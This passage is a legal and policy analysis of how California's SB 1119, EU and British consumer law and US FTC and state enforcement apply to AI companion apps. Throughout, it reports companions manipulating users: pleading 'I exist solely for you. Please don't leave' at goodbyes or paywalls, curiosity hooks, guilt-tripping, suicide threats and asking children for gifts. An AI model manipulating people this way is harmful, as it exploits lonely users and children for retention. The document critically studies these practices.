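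Benchmarks test a language model under conditions researchers choose. A companion app adds persona instructions, memories, notifications and a paywall, so a good model score is not evidence that the app is safe. Once the test questions are public, developers can also train their models to pass the test. Benchmarks are therefore best used to reject unsuitable models before a tester examines the finished product.

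### What California's SB 1119 requires

SB 1119 started as one of two similar bills. The other, AB 2023, would have required annual audits and given researchers access to audit data. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed its June 2026 text. CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026) records that the Senate moved the bill to its inactive file on August 30 at the request of Senator Steve Padilla, the author of SB 1119. AB 2023 lapsed when the session ended. Its author, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, joined Padilla as an author of SB 1119.

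From July 1, 2027, the enacted law requires an operator that allows minors to complete a risk assessment before it offers a new or substantially modified companion in California, and to take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. The assessment must summarise the operator's tests, cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted, and describe any tests of its own. An operator that used only public benchmarks must explain why. Read literally, the duty does not apply to an unchanged companion already on the market, whereas AB 2023 would have required a new assessment every year. In practice, most operators will change their models often enough to trigger the duty.

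The risks to be assessed are "covered harms", such as physical or financial harm and "severe" psychological harm to a reasonable child. A farewell that delays a child by a minute or two would not normally qualify, so an operator could leave it out of the assessment. But the law separately requires reasonable measures to stop a companion from, among other things, telling a child that it is capable of emotion, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, expressing romantic interest, or discouraging breaks. A plea such as "I'll be sad if you go" would fall under this requirement, and an auditor must examine the operator's measures to prevent such pleas.

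The operator must also publish a child safety policy that explains in general terms how the companion prevents harm, how the operator identifies children and how it handles a crisis. An operator that bars minors must publish an account of its age checks, but the law does not require it to assess risks or hire an auditor.

An operator must have its first audit by January 1, 2029, or before it makes its first companion public, whichever is later. It then needs an audit every two years, and another before any substantial change that its own assessment finds would increase the risk to children. Until 2032, operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year are exempt.

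That threshold excludes nearly all dedicated companion apps. Character.AI's August 2026 revenue equates to only $64 million a year, and the company already bars minors from open-ended chat. On Ma's figures, all companion apps together were earning about $600 million a year on mobile in early 2026. For the next few years, California's audits will therefore mostly cover general assistants from very large companies. This is defensible because far more children use those assistants, but the audits will largely miss the apps where researchers have found the most manipulation.

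### Who picks the auditor, and what the auditor checks

The operator chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for financial audits. This gives the auditor a reason to avoid upsetting the operator, which can hire someone else two years later if it dislikes the report.

California's main safeguard is a separate law, AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A registered auditor cannot audit its own work or have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It cannot assign anyone to an audit who worked for the operator on the same subject in the previous 12 months. People conducting an audit cannot seek a job with the operator during the audit, though they can accept one afterwards. Reasonable payment for the audit does not count as a conflict of interest.

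SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and AB 1405 determines which one applies. The stricter version has its own independence rules, forbids payment that depends on the result, and requires the lead auditor to certify the findings under penalty of perjury. It applies only if AB 1405 does not take effect by January 1, 2027. AB 1405 became law on September 9, 2026 and should take effect on January 1, 2027, so the version without those provisions will apply.

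AB 1405's independence rules bind registered auditors, but auditors need not register until January 1, 2029. Existing operators must have completed their first audits by that day, so an unregistered firm could carry out one of them in 2028 without being subject to the rules. SB 1119 would still require an "independent third-party auditor", but the version that applies does little to define that term. The state could largely close this gap by opening the register early and encouraging operators to use it.

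The audit standard is also vague. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and none seems to exist for manipulation by companions. AB 2023 would have required the attorney general to write audit regulations and certify auditors. Under the enacted laws, the Government Operations Agency, which will run the register, may adopt further professional standards but does not have to.

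An SB 1119 auditor checks whether the operator has policies and controls and follows them. The auditor gets access to "all documentation reasonably necessary", but the operator can require the auditor to read it on site and can restrict note-taking. The report must document how the operator tested its safeguards, but the auditor doesn't have to chat with the companion, and so could approve an operator's farewell policy without testing how the companion responds when a user says goodbye.

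An auditor who only checks paperwork can still find a test that the operator ran badly or ignored. But an audit of manipulation should include an independent goodbye test, and auditors should have access to retention experiments whether or not the operator considers them necessary. The agency could require both by regulation, if its authority over auditors' professional standards extends that far.

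### What stays confidential

*A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office on the bill's passage, describes mandatory audits "with findings submitted to the California Attorney General". But the operator has to submit only its own summary of the audit report, with a statement from a responsible officer that the summary is accurate. The attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause", and the operator can redact trade secrets and private information. The operator also has to publish a high-level summary on its website within 90 days of the report.

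| | AB 2023 (June 2026 text) | SB 1119 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Audit frequency | Every year | Every two years, plus before riskier changes |
| Who receives the full report | The attorney general | The operator; the attorney general for cause |
| Access for researchers | Yes, to anonymised and combined audit data, and to reports under confidentiality agreements | None provided |
| Annual public report by the attorney general | Yes, from 2028 | None provided |
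| Punitive damages | Listed | Not listed |

Cost may partly explain the cuts. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) warned of significant one-time costs for the attorney general to write regulations and major annual costs for the public report.

Some confidentiality is reasonable, because a full report could reveal how to get round a safety filter or include details of children's conversations. But these reasons do not apply to a table showing how often each companion resisted a goodbye. Without a common format, operators are likely to publish reassuring summaries that nobody can compare. If summaries had to include these rates, the number of tests and the method, parents could compare products and researchers could check the claims.

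In China, operators assess their own services but file the assessment with the provincial internet regulator before launch and when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. Officials review the filings every year. California's auditor comes from outside the company, but the state normally sees only a summary. A stronger system would combine an outside auditor with a full report to the regulator.

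### Complaints, penalties and lawsuits

Audits every two years will not catch a bad update quickly, so SB 1119 also relies on complaints. Operators must let outsiders report child-safety incidents to them, and the attorney general must open a public reporting channel by January 1, 2028. AB 2023 would also have let people see high-level summaries of other reports, but the enacted law leaves this out. Such summaries could have helped a parent learn that a companion's threat was not an isolated case.

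Public prosecutors can seek penalties for each affected child. Even a negligent violation carries a penalty of up to $5,000 a child, so one that affected seven children could cost more than the highest fine under China's measures. The money goes to the prosecutor's office, or to a state law-enforcement fund if the attorney general brought the case. Under the public enforcement provisions, only the attorney general can ask a court to order the conduct stopped.

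Children and parents can also sue, but only over actual harm from certain violations. They can sue over the crisis protocol, default settings, AI notices and measures against harmful output, but not over a skipped audit or a poor risk assessment. Emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". A teenager whom a companion made to feel guilty every night for a month might not meet that standard, and the case would then go ahead only if a prosecutor chose to bring it.

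A family that sues an operator can still obtain records that an audit leaves confidential, because courts can order the operator to hand over internal documents relevant to the claim, including those about retention experiments. The audit report may help by showing which documents exist, though the family would first need to persuade a court to let them see it.

### Too expensive or too weak

Industry groups objected mainly to the cost and detail of the requirements. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter on behalf of a coalition, called the March version of the bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless amended. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of the June version, records that the American Innovators Network warned of disproportionate costs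 for startups. TechNet complained that the bill overlapped with SB 243.

The objection about startups is partly fair, because audits have fixed costs that take a larger share of a small company's income. But a small app can harm an individual child as much as a large one can, and a complete exemption until 2032 is generous. Smaller operators could instead run a standard goodbye test each year and publish the result, which would cost far less than a full audit. The regulator could repeat the test on a sample of apps to discourage cheating.

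The final law also addresses several other complaints. Operators can cover similar companions with one audit and reuse an audit done under another law if its scope is similar. SB 1119 removes SB 243's separate duties towards known minors, which resolves much of the overlap.

Child advocates, by contrast, wanted stricter rules. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego thought AB 2023 did not go far enough, while Children Now and Encode supported the bill but wanted it strengthened, according to the Assembly privacy committee's April analysis. By July the institute was willing to support SB 1119 if the legislature amended it.

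The final law gave advocates more rules on companions' behaviour than AB 2023's June text did, but less oversight. It added bans on simulated romantic interest and on claims to be capable of emotion, though it requires only "reasonable measures" to prevent these outputs. It also made audits rarer and more secret. Supporters can argue that a law with weaker audits is better than none, particularly as Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots in 2025. That is persuasive for the behaviour rules, which start in July 2027 whether or not anyone has audited the operator, but less so for the audits. Legislators who want to know in 2029 whether the law is working will have only operators' summaries, complaints and whatever outside researchers can test for themselves.

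## European and British rules on unfair commercial practices

Legislators wrote the American and Chinese rules described so far with chatbots in mind. The main EU consumer law that already applies to AI companions, the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), does not mention them. The Directive bans businesses in any trade from misleading, pressuring or exploiting consumers, and it protects adults as well as children. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the Directive, the current rules also apply to foreign companies that target consumers in the EU.

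A practice can break the Directive by appearing on a blacklist of practices that are always unfair, by being misleading or aggressive, or by failing a general test of professional diligence. Suppose a companion writes, "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave." The Directive treats this message quite differently when a user is saying goodnight in a free app than when the user's free messages have run out and the app is offering a subscription.

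### Whether a reply is a commercial practice

The Directive covers any act or statement by a business that is "directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply of a product". The amended text, reproduced in *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)*, expressly counts digital services and digital content as products. Supply without a sale is enough, so a free app is not exempt.

A message shown at the paywall promotes a sale. If the message comes when the user says goodbye, an operator could argue that it is the product itself rather than marketing for it, just as a heroine begging her lover to stay is part of a novel. That argument is reasonable if the user asked for the scene. But a novel doesn't respond when the reader puts it down, so the argument is weaker when the companion is responding to a user's real decision to close the app.

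The operator is responsible even if a hobbyist wrote the character, because the operator's software supplies the reply. A single reply may count as a commercial practice. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that a cable television company's wrong information to one customer was a commercial practice, whether or not the company meant to mislead. An operator would therefore struggle to use the defence, left open by New York's wording, that one bad reply is not a "design feature".

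### Whose reactions count

Courts normally ask how a practice would affect the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". This is a judgement about typical behaviour and doesn't require a survey. Every tactic in the farewell experiments delayed the adults who talked to Jessie, which weakens the argument operators will make that the average consumer knows a companion is software and can simply close the app. Those adults presumably knew that too. The Court of Justice also accepted in 2024 that an average consumer can have cognitive biases.

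If a business aims a practice at a particular group, the practice is judged by its effect on the average member of that group. Rauh and colleagues report that Paradot's app store description offers "support, companionship, solace". An authority could argue that the description is aimed at people who lack those things, although the operator would reply that everyone wants them.

Article 5(3) protects vulnerable consumers whom a business did not specifically target. It applies when a practice is likely to distort the economic behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is especially susceptible because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the business could reasonably have foreseen this. A court then considers how the practice would affect the average member of that group.

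A 13-year-old or a user with severe depression would fit this wording. Loneliness is not on the list, though the Commission's 2021 guidance treats it as open and accepts that vulnerability can depend on circumstances. Foreseeability should be easier to prove for companions than for most products. Replika, for example, asks new users about their mental health in a long survey.

The word "only" limits the importance of the test in Article 5(3). If a plea is likely to change the average adult's decision, an authority can use the ordinary test without proving that anyone was vulnerable. Article 5(3) matters more for messages that most adults would ignore, such as a companion telling a child that it will be sad without a present.

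### Misleading and aggressive practices

A misleading practice gives false information or leaves out important information in a way that is likely to change a consumer's decision. A companion's claim that "I exist solely for you" is untrue. Few adults would take it as a factual description of the service, but a nine-year-old might. It is easier to show that claims about features are misleading. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky, Nomi and Replika made misleading claims about what their characters could do, such as having "infinite" memory.

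An aggressive practice uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair a consumer's freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting "a position of power in relation to the consumer" to apply pressure, with or without force. This is probably the best description of a companion's plea. The operator controls whether a companion the user loves will be available tomorrow, and it stores whatever the user has confided. Someone who has had the same companion for two years may feel much more pressure from this than someone who downloaded the app last week.

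Courts deciding whether a practice is aggressive consider, among other things, the timing and persistence of the pressure, abusive language and obstacles to ending a contract. They also consider whether the business exploited a serious misfortune that it knew about. A companion whose stored memory includes the death of the user's father might mention him when the subscription is about to lapse. The operator might say that no employee knew of the death, much as operators claim not to know users' ages under rules that require actual knowledge. It is unclear whether information held only in software would count as knowledge.

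The requirement that the impairment be significant is harder to meet. In the farewell experiment, a plea of need added 26 seconds, which a court could reasonably find too trivial. It would be less likely to find the impairment trivial if a companion pleaded five times in a row or threatened suicide.

### Whether staying is a transactional decision

Misleading and aggressive practices are unlawful only if they are likely to make consumers take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. The Directive defines this as a decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or give up a product, or to use a contractual right. In 2013 the Court of Justice held that it also covers closely related decisions, such as entering a shop. Staying in a free chat for ten more minutes is not obviously a transactional decision.

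The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive counts continuing to use a service, for instance by scrolling through a feed, as a transactional decision, along with viewing advertisements. If that is right, the Directive can apply to a companion's manipulative reply to a user's goodbye, even in an app that never charges. But the guidance does not bind courts, and the Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the point.

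The Commission's new proposal would write this interpretation into law. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes that as consolidating how the current Directive is already understood. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts*, the Commission was considering in early 2025 whether to broaden the definition. Operators could argue that this would be unnecessary if the definition already covered the case. The guidance is still the better reading for apps funded by advertising, where the operator sells the user's time.

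This doubt does not arise when a paying user tries to cancel. When the researchers told Nomi's companion they were going to unsubscribe, it begged them to stay. That reply concerned a decision to keep or end a paid service, which clearly falls within the definition.

The table applies each step to the test message.

| Step | At a goodbye in a free app | At a paywall |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial practice | Probably, as part of supplying the service | Yes, it promotes a purchase |
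| Misleading | Unlikely for adults, more plausible for young children | Similar, but stronger if it suggests the companion will vanish |
| Undue influence | Arguable for attached users, especially if the companion persists | More likely, because the pressure is tied to payment |
| Transactional decision | Yes on the Commission's reading, but no court ruling | Yes |
| Evidence that it changes decisions | Experiments show short delays | No comparable experiment on purchases |

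The strongest evidence therefore concerns the case with the weaker legal basis. The farewell experiments measured time and messages, not spending, so an authority bringing a paywall case would have to argue from them by analogy or obtain the operator's own sales tests. The Directive makes this easier because the authority need only show that a practice is likely to change users' decisions, not that it changed a particular user's decision.

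### How close the blacklist comes

Annex I of the Directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so an authority doesn't have to prove any effect on consumers. Several of these practices resemble things AI companions do.

| Item | What it bans | Closest companion behaviour | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Falsely saying an offer lasts only a very short time, to force a quick decision | "Upgrade tonight or you'll lose me" | A real limit, accurately described, is not false |
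| 24 | Giving the impression that consumers "cannot leave the premises until a contract is formed" | "No, you're not going" | An app is not premises, and the companion demands no contract |
| 26 | Persistent, unwanted solicitations by phone, email or other remote media | Repeated notifications asking where the user is | The user may have agreed to notifications, and the message may not promote anything |
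| 28 | Advertisements that directly urge children to buy, or to get their parents to | A companion asking a child for a gift from the shop | A plea to stay does not ask for a purchase |
| 30 | Telling consumers that the trader's "job or livelihood" depends on the sale | "I'll disappear if you don't subscribe" | The companion is not the trader and has no livelihood |

Item 28 is the closest fit. A companion that tells a child to buy it a necklace is making a direct appeal, and the main dispute would be whether a chat message is an advertisement. National courts have applied the rule to games. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a game company broke the rule by urging players, in youthful language, to improve their characters, even though the products were sold on another page.

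Item 7 would cover a false countdown on a companion's availability, but not most artificial scarcity. BIMOBIMO's daily message limit, for example, was real, even though the companion's quarrels used it up in a way that suited the provider.

Item 30 bans appeals to pity about the livelihood of the "trader", which means the business, not the companion character. An operator close to bankruptcy that told users it would have to close unless they subscribed might therefore come closer to breaking this rule than any character that pleads with users out of love. The rule can apply even if the operator's claim is true.

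Item 25 bans salespeople from ignoring a consumer's request to leave the consumer's home. It may be the best comparison for a companion that keeps talking when a user tries to leave a chat, for example by saying "goodnight", but it applies only to personal visits.

An authority can't extend the Directive's list of banned practices by analogy, because only the listed practices can be treated as unfair without a case-by-case assessment. A plea's similarity to a listed practice can still support an argument that the plea is aggressive. Member states can't add manipulative farewells to the list either, because the Directive sets a maximum as well as a minimum level of protection. However, they can restrict commercial practices to protect consumers' health and safety, so a country could try to justify its own rule on companions on those grounds.

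### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Neither ban requires a transactional decision, so it doesn't matter whether staying in a chat counts as one. The maximum fine for most companies is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

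Both bans apply only if the distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. According to the Act's introductory text, significant harm means important effects on people's physical or psychological health or their finances, and can build up over time. A curiosity hook that delays someone by a minute and a half falls far below that threshold. A companion that threatens suicide when a user breaks up with it, as one participant described in Chen and Hiniker's interviews, could well meet it if the user were already at risk.

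Most companion behaviour falls between those examples, and there is little evidence about it. Kirk and colleagues found no measurable average effect on emotional health, so an authority would need evidence of serious harm to particular people or to a group such as isolated teenagers.

The word "purposefully" creates another difficulty, because a model can learn from fiction to plead without anyone intending it. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities omits that word and covers effects as well as objectives, so it suits accidental behaviour better. But an adult who is merely lonely may not fit any of its three categories. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, observes that the Act's drafters were not thinking of relationships with conversational AI.

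### Why the Digital Services Act barely applies

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. It applies only to online platforms, which store information for users and make it available to the public, whereas a companion's replies, including any manipulative farewells, are private. Character.AI's catalogue of user-written characters might count as a platform. Article 25 could then cover how the catalogue is presented, but probably not conversations with the characters.

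Even where an app is a platform, Article 25 does not apply to practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law already covers. If a companion's plea for the user to stay is a commercial practice, the Directive covers it instead. Article 25 therefore covers very little of what companions do. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls this a gap that legislators left deliberately.

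### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission published its proposal on November 11, 2026. It would repeal the Directive and replace it with a regulation that applies directly in all member states. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on it. EU laws of this size usually take well over a year to negotiate, and this one would apply 12 months after entering into force, so the new rules are unlikely to apply before 2028.

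Article 3(3) would make continued use of a service a transactional decision, which would settle the argument about free companions. Article 10 would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to every business that has an interface. It is less clear whether an "interface" includes the sentences in a chat. Legislators could clarify this, because manipulation in companion apps often happens in the chat itself.

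The proposal would also add ten digital dark patterns to the blacklist. They include fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). A companion that pleads again after a second goodbye might break the rule on repeated attempts, but a single plea or curiosity hook presumably would not. The rule on fake notifications might affect Linky, where Rauh and colleagues found it hard to tell alerts about AI characters from alerts about human users.

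Article 17 deals with addictive design. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this term had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text. The article covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and "certain AI interactions", but it mostly requires businesses only to let users switch these features off.

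An off switch is a poor remedy for companion messages that plead with users to stay, because the most attached users are probably the least likely to look for it. The Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models. Among people who supported EU action in its consultation, 58% preferred an opt-in. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, also worries that businesses will use the switch to defend designs that are already unlawful manipulation. The final text should rule out this defence.

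ITIF (2026), the Washington think tank that published Ambrose's report on chatbots and children, objects to the whole category. Patrick Grady, its head of European tech policy, says there is no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction and that the Commission confuses addiction with attention. A 21-day trial gives this some support, since it found word games more habit-forming than companions. But consumer law covers practices that distort people's decisions, whether or not they cause addiction, and someone can lose an hour's sleep to a manipulative design without being addicted. The Commission estimates that the measures would prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, including the value of lost time.

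The definition of a vulnerable consumer would also change, to cover disability, age, credulity and any "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal is more critical. There is reason for concern, because the wording could protect fewer lonely people than the Commission's 2021 guidance does now. A recently bereaved user would probably qualify, but a student with few friends might not.

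Some of the clearest benefits for companion users are in the rules on payment:

- Prices in paid-for virtual currency, such as companion apps' coins and gems, would need a real-money equivalent.
- Such currencies would be off by default for minors, until a parent approved them, in products that are directed at minors or that minors are known to use.
- Businesses could not sell minors loot boxes, which are virtual purchases with unknown contents, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). Linky's randomly drawn cards look like an example.
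- Businesses could not use profiling to set personalised prices in a way likely to harm a customer whom they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor or vulnerable.

The last rule would make it riskier for an operator to raise prices for users it had identified as dependent. But businesses would have no duty to collect extra data to identify vulnerable consumers, so an operator that avoided looking for dependence would face less legal risk than one that measured it.

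Any breach of the new digital rules would automatically be an unfair practice. In some cross-border cases, the Commission could investigate directly and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

### The KIDS Act

The Commission made a separate proposal, the KIDS Act, on September 17, 2026. According to Roeingh, Article 14 would apply to AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can access. Their providers would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". "I exist solely for you" is close to a textbook example, whether the companion says it at a goodbye, at a paywall or in the middle of a chat.

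Providers would have to assess risks before launch and monitor them afterwards, though small and very small companies would be exempt from the monitoring. By default, a chatbot could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations unless safety required it, much like the rule in California's SB 1119. Operators of social networks, video platforms or games that include a companion could not activate it automatically or encourage minors to use it.

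Roeingh mainly objects that the proposal requires providers to predict when attachment will become dependency but does not define the boundary between them. A comforting reply may be harmless once and still contribute to a child's dependency when the companion repeats it every night. Regulators could begin with the early signs of dependency that Kirk and colleagues measured. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 does not expressly cover model training, which is one way that chatbots become so agreeable. This gap may be smaller than it sounds, because a provider that must prevent the behaviour will have to change the training if nothing else works.

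The KIDS Act would leave adults to rely on the Digital Fairness Act and its off switch, unless an authority could show that an AI companion's plea was manipulative or aggressive.

### British law

Britain kept the Directive's approach after leaving the EU, and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the earlier regulations in April 2025. *Unfair commercial practices*, guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), lists 32 practices that are always unfair. Most others are unfair only if they are likely to change the average consumer's transactional decision. The list still includes the rules on leaving premises and on a trader's livelihood, so the analogies have the same strengths and limits as in the EU.

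The British definition of vulnerability is broader. It covers age, physical or mental health, credulity and "the circumstances they are in", which need not be grave. A court could more easily treat recently divorced or isolated users as vulnerable. The CMA would still have to show that these users formed a clearly identifiable group and that the operator could have foreseen their susceptibility. Neither should be very difficult to show for an app that advertises itself as a cure for loneliness.

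Britain has no equivalent of the clause that would make continued use a transactional decision throughout the EU. The operator of a free app accused over its companion's response to a goodbye could therefore still argue that the user had made no decision the Act covers. A case over the paywall message would be easier to bring, as it is under the Directive.

The largest change is in enforcement. The CMA used to have to persuade a court that a company had broken consumer law. It can now decide this itself, subject to appeal, and can order the company to stop and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher. An operator of Character.AI's size, with annual turnover of about $64 million, could be fined up to $6.4 million.

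Britain's main move on chatbots in 2026 was in online safety law. In February the government said it would make all AI chatbot providers comply with the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. It also announced a consultation on children's online safety, including possible restrictions on their use of chatbots. The illegal content duties would not affect most manipulative farewells, such as a chatbot telling a departing user that it will miss them, because these messages are not illegal.

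### Enforcement so far

No consumer authority in the EU or Britain appears to have penalised an operator for an AI companion's emotional pressure on users. Italy fined Replika's operator, but for breaching data protection law. The CMA's first cases under its new powers, opened in November 2025, concerned hidden charges and pressure selling by businesses such as ticket sites and driving schools.

The nearest precedents come from games. In March 2025 the EU's network of consumer authorities took action against the publisher of *Star Stable*, an online horse game popular with children, over direct appeals to children to buy and time-limited offers. In January 2026 Italy's competition authority opened investigations into two mobile games from Activision Blizzard, partly over designs it suspected of pushing players, including children, to play longer and spend more. These cases show that authorities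 will apply the general rules to engagement when it is linked to spending. A case against an AI companion that took up users' time without pushing them to spend would go further than these precedents.

General rules are slow to enforce because an authority has to establish unfairness in each case. Domínguez de Olazábal says that deceptive design spread even though existing law often already prohibited it. Enforcement is harder still with AI companions because the evidence is in private conversations. A user who was only briefly delayed by a companion's plea to stay is unlikely to complain, and may be embarrassed to show a regulator the chat.

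An authority could more easily start with billing. Rauh and colleagues searched 13,984 Google Play reviews of the five apps they audited for the problems their audit had found. One Linky user complained that "you can't cancel subscriptions", and a Nomi user said they had paid but still could not use the promised features. Under the current Directive, an authority could investigate late price disclosure, exaggerated claims about memory and obstructed cancellation without first deciding whether staying in a chat is a transaction. It could also use the investigation to demand records of the operator's retention experiments, which might show whether the pleas were bringing in money.

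## American consumer law, and how general rules compare with specific bans

The United States also has general consumer law that applies to AI companions, but no federal counterpart to Europe's blacklist. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and most states have similar statutes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal law, and state attorneys general enforce their states' laws. Both can sue an operator whose companion begs users to stay, even without a law specific to chatbots, but they must show that the begging is unfair or deceptive.

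### The two federal tests

Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices or conduct regarding a product. If a business targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the practice, such as a reasonable 13-year-old for an app aimed at 13-year-olds. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the business meant to mislead anyone.

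A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A practice can be unfair even if the company makes no false statement. Congress added this three-part test to the Federal Trade Commission Act in 1994.

The table applies both tests to a user who says goodnight in a free app and knows that the companion is an AI.

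| Element | "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave" | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to mislead | Weak for adults, stronger for young children | Weak, unless the "one more thing" is invented or trivial |
| Likely to affect conduct | Yes, it delays people | Yes, it delays people for longer |
| Substantial injury | Weak for a single delay | Weak for a single delay |
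| Not reasonably avoidable | Arguable for children and very attached users | Weak, because the user can close the app |
| Benefits do not outweigh the injury | Fairly easy to show | Fairly easy to show |

The last element is the easiest because a companion can be good company all evening and still say goodnight politely.

The hardest part of a deception claim is proving that the plea misleads anyone. An adult who knows that the companion is software has no false belief about what it is, though the FTC could argue that such a person can still half-believe it will be lonely. But the woman whose Character.AI companion threatened suicide told Chen and Hiniker that it scared her even though she knew the character was not real. She was pressured rather than deceived. European law covers pressure separately, as an aggressive practice, while the FTC has to treat it as unfairness and prove an injury.

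That injury is the hardest part of the unfairness test to prove. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC said that substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety, and that emotional harm will not ordinarily be enough. It also accepted that a small harm to many people can count. In the farewell experiment, the curiosity hook kept people for 82 extra seconds, so an app that used it on a million goodbyes a day would take about 22,800 hours of users' time daily. It is doubtful that a court would treat that time as an injury. In a 2016 case over children's in-app purchases, a federal judge counted the time parents spent seeking refunds from Amazon, but those parents had also lost money.

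If users know that the companion is an AI, the injury also looks easier to avoid, because they could leave. This argument is less convincing for children or for people who have come to depend on the companion.

Both tests are much easier to meet when the companion is selling something. In 2024 the FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney settled a case against NGL Labs, whose anonymous messaging app was popular with teenagers. They alleged that the company sent users fake messages that seemed to come from people they knew, then sold a subscription that supposedly revealed the sender. The company agreed to pay $5 million and stop offering anonymous messaging apps to minors. The scheme was in effect a curiosity hook that users paid for, but NGL allegedly lied about who wrote the messages, whereas companion users know who is writing to them.

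### What the FTC has done about chatbots

On September 11, 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. It used its power to conduct studies that, according to its announcement, "do not have a specific law enforcement purpose". It asked how the companies evaluate the safety of their companions and limit children's use of them (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). The study also covers how the companies make money from chatbots (Swift and Miller, 2025, *Google, Meta, OpenAI, others hit by US FTC investigative demand over chatbots*).

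That last subject could produce the most useful evidence, because operators' records may show whether emotional appeals bring in revenue. Melissa Holyoak, then an FTC commissioner, had called for such a study after reports that employees might have warned their companies about doing too little to protect young users. But the study left out Replika, Chai, PolyBuzz and Talkie, all of which used manipulative farewells in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues.

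The FTC began a separate investigation in the summer of 2026. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency was looking into possible consumer-protection violations and wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The investigation could lead to a lawsuit, but those subjects suggest that companions' emotional appeals are not its main concern.

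Even a successful federal case might not cost an operator much. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can seek fines if the company breaks an FTC order or a specific rule, or knowingly does something the FTC has already found unlawful in another case. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the agency's main shortcut for getting money back for consumers through the courts. State attorneys general can often seek penalties for a first violation, which is one reason they now bring the important cases.

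### The attorneys general's letter

In December 2025, attorneys general from more than 40 states and territories wrote to AI developers about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The recipients included the largest AI companies and the operators of Replika, Chai, Nomi and Character.AI. The letter, as quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, describes "manipulating users to increase retention" as a dark pattern that can impair people's autonomy.

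The letter is not law, and a court could reject its broad view of dark patterns, but it has practical value as a warning. Many state statutes allow penalties, or higher penalties, for wilful violations, and a company that received the letter will find it harder to claim that nobody had warned it about the problem.

### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

Kentucky sued Character.AI on January 8, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) described the case as the first chatbot harm suit from any state. The state alleges that the platform "preys upon children's inability to distinguish between real and artificial 'friends'", according to Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). This argument deals well with users who know that a companion is an AI, because a child may know the word "AI"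 and still misunderstand what kind of friend it is.

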